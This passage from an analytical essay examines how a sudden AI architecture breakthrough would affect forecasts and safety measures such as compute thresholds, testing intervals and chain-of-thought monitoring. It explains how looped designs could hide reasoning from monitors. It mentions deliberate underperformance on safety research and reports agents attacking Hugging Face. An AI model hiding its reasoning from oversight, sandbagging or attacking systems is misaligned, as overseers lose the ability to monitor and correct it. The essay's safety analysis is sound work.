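The first row counts the transformer twice. In the last row, AI reaches the target later than it would on the simple trend, even with the possible successor included. A forecaster who believes that rare breakthroughs caused most past progress should therefore expect slow progress until the next one, and may predict a later date than someone who ignores breakthroughs.

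The last row is probably too pessimistic, because part of the transformer's contribution may continue as long as budgets grow. In Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, the total efficiency gain of 21,400× by 2025 falls to 155× if the budget stays at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months on developers' actual budgets and every 13 months on the fixed one. Nearly all of the 155× came from switching to the transformer.

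The notes argue that, in a world with constant compute, this could move a forecast in either direction. If past progress on a fixed budget was slower than people thought, future progress should be slower too. But if different ideas become useful at different scales, past progress is a weaker guide to future progress. There could be many good ideas for training runs of 10^32 operations that bring no benefit at 10^27, and nobody has had a reason to look for them. This argument is more speculative because it relies on ideas that nobody has found yet, but it is a good reason for more uncertainty.

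### Surveys and hazard rates

Surveys avoid double counting because they don't add up separate causes. Respondents can account for breakthroughs however they like, but readers can't tell from the answers how they did so, and the answers are often inconsistent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of all occupations. The two events are so similar that no plausible view about breakthroughs could explain a 69-year gap.

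People's overall forecasts can also differ widely from what a model produces using their own assumptions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the two for a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. Cotra's model gave about 35% when run with the same group's forecasts of compute prices, spending and similar inputs. Perhaps the superforecasters thought that compute was not enough and that AI would also need discoveries that might not happen, but the numbers alone are not enough to establish this.

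A hazard rate gives only the frequency of breakthroughs, so a forecaster has to decide how large an advance must be to count as one. The rate of 1/9 a year, based on the transformer's age, is for a successor as important as the transformer. Greenblatt gives a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI fully automates AI research. If full automation is 5.6 years away, that is about 1.9% a year, roughly a sixth of the first rate. At this lower rate, even if a breakthrough brought a 100× gain, AI would still reach the target at 5.6 years in 90% of cases.

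A forecaster can combine hazard rates with a model, as in the example above, while survey answers are more useful as a check on the result. If the model's result and the survey answers differ by decades, the forecaster should look for an assumption in the model that respondents reject, such as that current methods will work with enough compute.

### What should change a forecast

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped develop the AI Futures Model, each adjust its results by hand. Lifland moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages, and his 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median and made both early and late dates more likely. His adjustment better suits the possibility of a new architecture, because a discovery would bring the date forward and the lack of one could delay it.

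Correcting mistakes in a model can change a forecast more than new evidence does. When the developers replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, their median date for fully automated coding became three to five years later. They attribute more of the change to better modelling than to anything AI systems had done in the meantime. One mistake in the old model was leaving out diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency.

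A forecast should change most if well-tuned models at several sizes show that a new architecture's advantage over the transformer grows with compute. A forecaster could then estimate the breakthrough's date from the fitted curves instead of treating it as a random event. A sharp fall in the compute needed to match an existing model would also be useful evidence, though better data could cause that too. A jump on one benchmark is much weaker evidence, since the rise on ARC-AGI-3 showed up so little in the broader index.

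After an apparent jump, the next few releases help show whether capability has risen once or is now growing faster. If the lead over the old trend stays the same, the forecaster should move the predicted date earlier once, by the size of the gain. If the lead keeps growing, the forecaster should also raise the growth rate.

Kokotajlo also plans to watch the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and whether AI revenue grows fourfold or only twofold in a year. These measure the overall pace of progress, so forecasters can't use them to distinguish the effect of a new architecture from that of more compute or better training. He worries that METR will have largely stopped measuring task lengths by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and test. Forecasters might then be unable to tell a sudden acceleration from steady growth.

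The absence of a discovery is also evidence. If two years pass in the example without one, the target is 3.6 years away, and a 100× gain could still bring it forward to 1.7 years away. But the chance of a discovery in time for that earliest date has fallen from 34% to 17%, even though the hazard has not changed.

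## What the possibility of a jump means for safety preparation

Many AI safeguards depend on the assumption that each new model will be only somewhat more capable than the last, or that training compute is a good guide to capability. A much better architecture would undermine both assumptions. Developers also supervise their models partly by reading the models' written reasoning, which might not work as well if models with the new architecture reason differently.

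### Tests at set intervals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold interval but allowed six months' worth of fine-tuning improvements to build up between tests. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

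Suppose a developer trains a new architecture with the same physical compute as its previous model. With a 10× gain, the new model passes the fourfold mark 40% of the way through training. With a 1,000× gain, it passes four successive fourfold marks, after about six hours, one day, four days and 15 days of a 60-day run.

Careful testing takes longer than the first few of these gaps. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time. A developer with a 1,000× gain would therefore have to pause training for each round of tests or continue training before the tests were finished.

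The developer also has to know how large the gain is. It can estimate this from a scaling ladder, but the estimate may be poor for a design that nobody has trained at full size. If the developer counted only physical compute, the new run would look no bigger than the last one and wouldn't trigger any test.

Tests at fixed dates don't require an estimate of the gain, but they can come too late. At 12× growth a year, effective compute normally grows 1.9× between tests three months apart. If a 10× gain arrives just after one test, the model at the next test will be 14 months of progress ahead of the last one tested.

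OpenAI's current framework relies more on what a model can do. The company put Astra in its highest category for cyber risk because, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI also requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. These rules would apply to a new architecture however much compute it used, provided someone ran the tests in time.

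### Thresholds in training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The table shows how well this threshold and three other safeguards would work if the gain were the same at every scale.

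| Safeguard | With a 10× gain | With a 1,000× gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test after every 4× in effective compute | One test due during the run | Four tests due during the run |
| Test every three months | Up to 14 months of progress between tests | Up to three years of progress between tests |
| EU threshold of 10^25 operations | Same capability at 10^24 | Same capability at 10^22 |
| Proposed cap of 10^24 operations | Allows the equal of a 10^25 transformer | Allows the equal of a 10^27 transformer |

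The EU threshold would still cover a leading developer that used the new architecture in a run of 10^26 operations, but not the smaller developers who followed. At the pace of its V3 training run, DeepSeek could perform 10^24 operations in 17 days. Ten H100 chips could perform 10^22 in about a month, so after a 1,000× gain, thousands of organisations could build a model that would previously have needed enough compute to cross the threshold.

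The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve. But officials first have to learn that such a model exists, and a small training run is easy to overlook.

### Caps on compute and limits on research

Some proposals would limit compute to stop dangerous AI from being built. In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. The agreement's drafters expected better algorithms to cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, so they also wanted to ban research on algorithms, which they admitted would be controversial.

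If efficiency tripled every year, developers could in a little over four years match today's largest models without breaking the cap. Forethought thinks efficiency would grow more slowly under a cap, because many past improvements became valuable only as budgets grew. If it instead doubled every 13 months, which is Forethought's estimate for a fixed budget, matching those models would take about seven years. A cap would then work better than its supporters expected, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

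A cap would also shrink some jumps. The hypothetical architecture described earlier overtakes the transformer at 10^21 operations and reaches a 44× gain at 10^26. At 10^24, the most the cap would allow, its gain would be about 10×.

Limits on research look less promising if compute keeps growing. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Forethought uses as its example, would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing work on algorithms. If the hypothetical architecture's curve held that far, its gain at 10^32 would be about 4,000×, an advantage that researchers could hardly miss.

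Forethought calls this moderate evidence that limits on research would fail without limits on compute. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it. However, it knows of no clean measurement of this. The argument also does not apply to an architecture whose gain is just as large in small models.

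Byrnes expects that kind of architecture, so he thinks compute rules would hardly matter. He guesses that training a brain-like AI would take about 2×10^22 operations, a fiftieth of the proposed cap. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could train such an AI once they knew how. He thinks it would then be only "marginally helpful" to know where all the giant data centres are and what they are running.

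He thinks the dangerous research is people experimenting with small models and publishing the results, and that governments are very unlikely to regulate it. He also worries that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can present their alternatives as safer.

Forethought and Byrnes disagree about compute caps mainly because they imagine different discoveries. A cap is useful if the next architecture needs a lot of compute to show its advantage, as the transformer did to some extent, but it does little if the architecture works well on a few chips. So far there is much more evidence of architectures that need a lot of compute, but a government that relied on a cap alone would have no defence against one that didn't.

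### Why today's models reason in readable text

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. Developers use other AI models, called monitors, to read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with about 40 authors, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains why this method depends on the transformer.

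In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes to work out the plan, and it has to write down its progress between passes, where a monitor can read it.

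Developers can usually understand these notes because the model learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed. The notes can leave out important reasoning, and some harmful actions may need too little thought for the model to write anything down.

An architecture could remove the need for notes by sending a model's internal results back to an earlier layer. These results are lists of thousands of numbers, which AI researchers sometimes call "neuralese" because people can't read them. In a looped transformer, the same group of layers runs several times on each token. If a model has four layers and runs the middle two layers three times, each token gets eight layers of processing. Looping a 100-layer model ten times would let it work out the whole plan in the example without writing anything down.

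Developers have two commercial reasons to use this kind of design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50–90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy through distillation.

A paradigm like the one Byrnes expects could remove both features that monitoring relies on. It might not need to write down intermediate results, and since it wouldn't learn mainly by imitating human text, any notes it did write might be hard to understand.

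### What happened with Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra's architecture. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts the reply from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper on monitorability. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but didn't deny the use of looping.

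If his figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Astral Codex Ten points out that doubling a model's depth has similar safety implications whether developers loop its layers or build twice as many. Several critics were more worried about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

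On the day it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well both models solved competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra succeeded about half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

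Architecture's role is unclear. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but that statement doesn't cover the improvement in reasoning without text. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

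An architecture could therefore weaken monitoring by lowering the loss, even if it had no loops. If the loss falls gradually, developers have several models in which to notice the problem and look for a replacement. A jump could bring the same decline in one model.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Coverage is more important to watch when the architecture changes, because a looped model could write clear text that omits much of its reasoning.

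Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But a new architecture wasn't the cause in any of the three, and the method can't help with a model that doesn't write down its reasoning.

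### Safeguards that depend less on the design

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that safety cases based on monitoring a model's reasoning will work only if the most advanced AIs "keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning, or if another model can translate their reasoning into text. A developer that switched to a very different design would probably have to rebuild its safety case.

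Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal numbers, don't need the model to write anything. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Pachocki named activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in those numbers, as a possible addition to reading chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues think interpretability needs further breakthroughs before it becomes a reliable way to oversee AI agents. Researchers could retrain a simple classifier of internal numbers to work with many architectures, but a tool that traces attention would be useless on a network without attention.

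Monitoring a model's actions depends least on its architecture. OpenAI found that many highly destructive acts are obvious from the model's actions alone. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to catch this way. For example, if a model does badly at safety research, its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose.

### Preparing early or learning from each model

Byrnes argues that safety researchers should work out how to align and test a new kind of AI while it still looks irrelevant, because the takeoff he expects would leave too little time to do so later. He studies the brain for this reason.

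The alternative is to learn from each generation of models and use AI to help with the safety work. This strategy suits the view that language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, which Byrnes estimates is held by over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls on training and testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and its experience of using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for customers.

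Byrnes thinks this would fail with a new paradigm. He expects that by the time the new AIs were good enough to help with alignment, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to solve alignment. Tests would also go out of date quickly if the AI kept learning, since it might fail a task one day and work out how to do it later.

Each strategy has serious drawbacks if its assumption is wrong. Suppose researchers need 18 months to adapt tests and monitoring to a new architecture. If the architecture becomes dangerous six months after its first impressive results, those who waited for the results are a year late. If that takes five years, they lose nothing by waiting and can study the real system instead of guessing. Those who prepared early may have spent years on a design that nobody built, while current models were already breaking into other companies' systems.

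The second strategy deserves most of the effort, because a gradual transition is more likely and because lessons from real models are more reliable. But Greenblatt's estimate of a 10% chance of a jump worth two years or more, before AI fully automates AI research, is high enough to justify some early preparation. If early preparation is useful only when such a jump happens, it has to be ten times as valuable in that case to match work that is useful either way. The first few researchers on a neglected problem could plausibly add that much value, but someone who joins after a thousand others is much less likely to.

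### Measures that help in both cases

Triggers based on capability are useful whether progress is gradual or sudden. Pachocki proposed a related trigger in November 2026. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. Sam Altman backed the idea, but Pachocki did not say where the initial limit should be.

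A limit on loss has two advantages over a limit on compute. It automatically accounts for a better architecture, and developers can measure loss throughout training and stop a run when it reaches the limit. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, a later model began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

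A jump could cover that remaining distance in one run. Nobody knows how much of the loss is irreducible, but suppose 0.50 of it is. The reducible part is then 0.26, and a 10× compute-equivalent gain would cut that part by 19% to 30%, depending on the scaling exponent. The total loss would fall to between 0.68 and 0.71.

Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data and that reasoning in text makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. Hidden loops might have a similar effect if they helped more with long problems than with predicting the next word. A brain-like AI that didn't predict text would have no perplexity to measure. Developers therefore also need to test for dangerous abilities directly.

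Scaling up in stages gives them time to run those tests. Suppose a developer has an architecture with a 1,000× gain and usually trains with 10^26 operations. It could begin at 10^23, where the new model should match its current one, and increase compute fourfold at a time. It would reach full scale in five steps, and two weeks of tests after each would add ten weeks, while the gain is worth almost three years of progress at 12× a year. A developer that alone has the architecture can easily spare ten weeks, but one that fears a rival is close behind may not think it can, so a shared rule would help.

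Disclosing architectural changes does little harm if progress turns out to be gradual, and gives outsiders early warning if there is a jump. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers who deploy a new architecture without a readable chain of thought explain their decision in the system card. Outsiders learned about Astra's looping from a press report, and Pachocki promised further details later. Full disclosure would help rivals copy the design, but a developer could publish the maximum depth of computation between written tokens, or the model's results on tests taken without written reasoning, and show the design itself only to independent evaluators.
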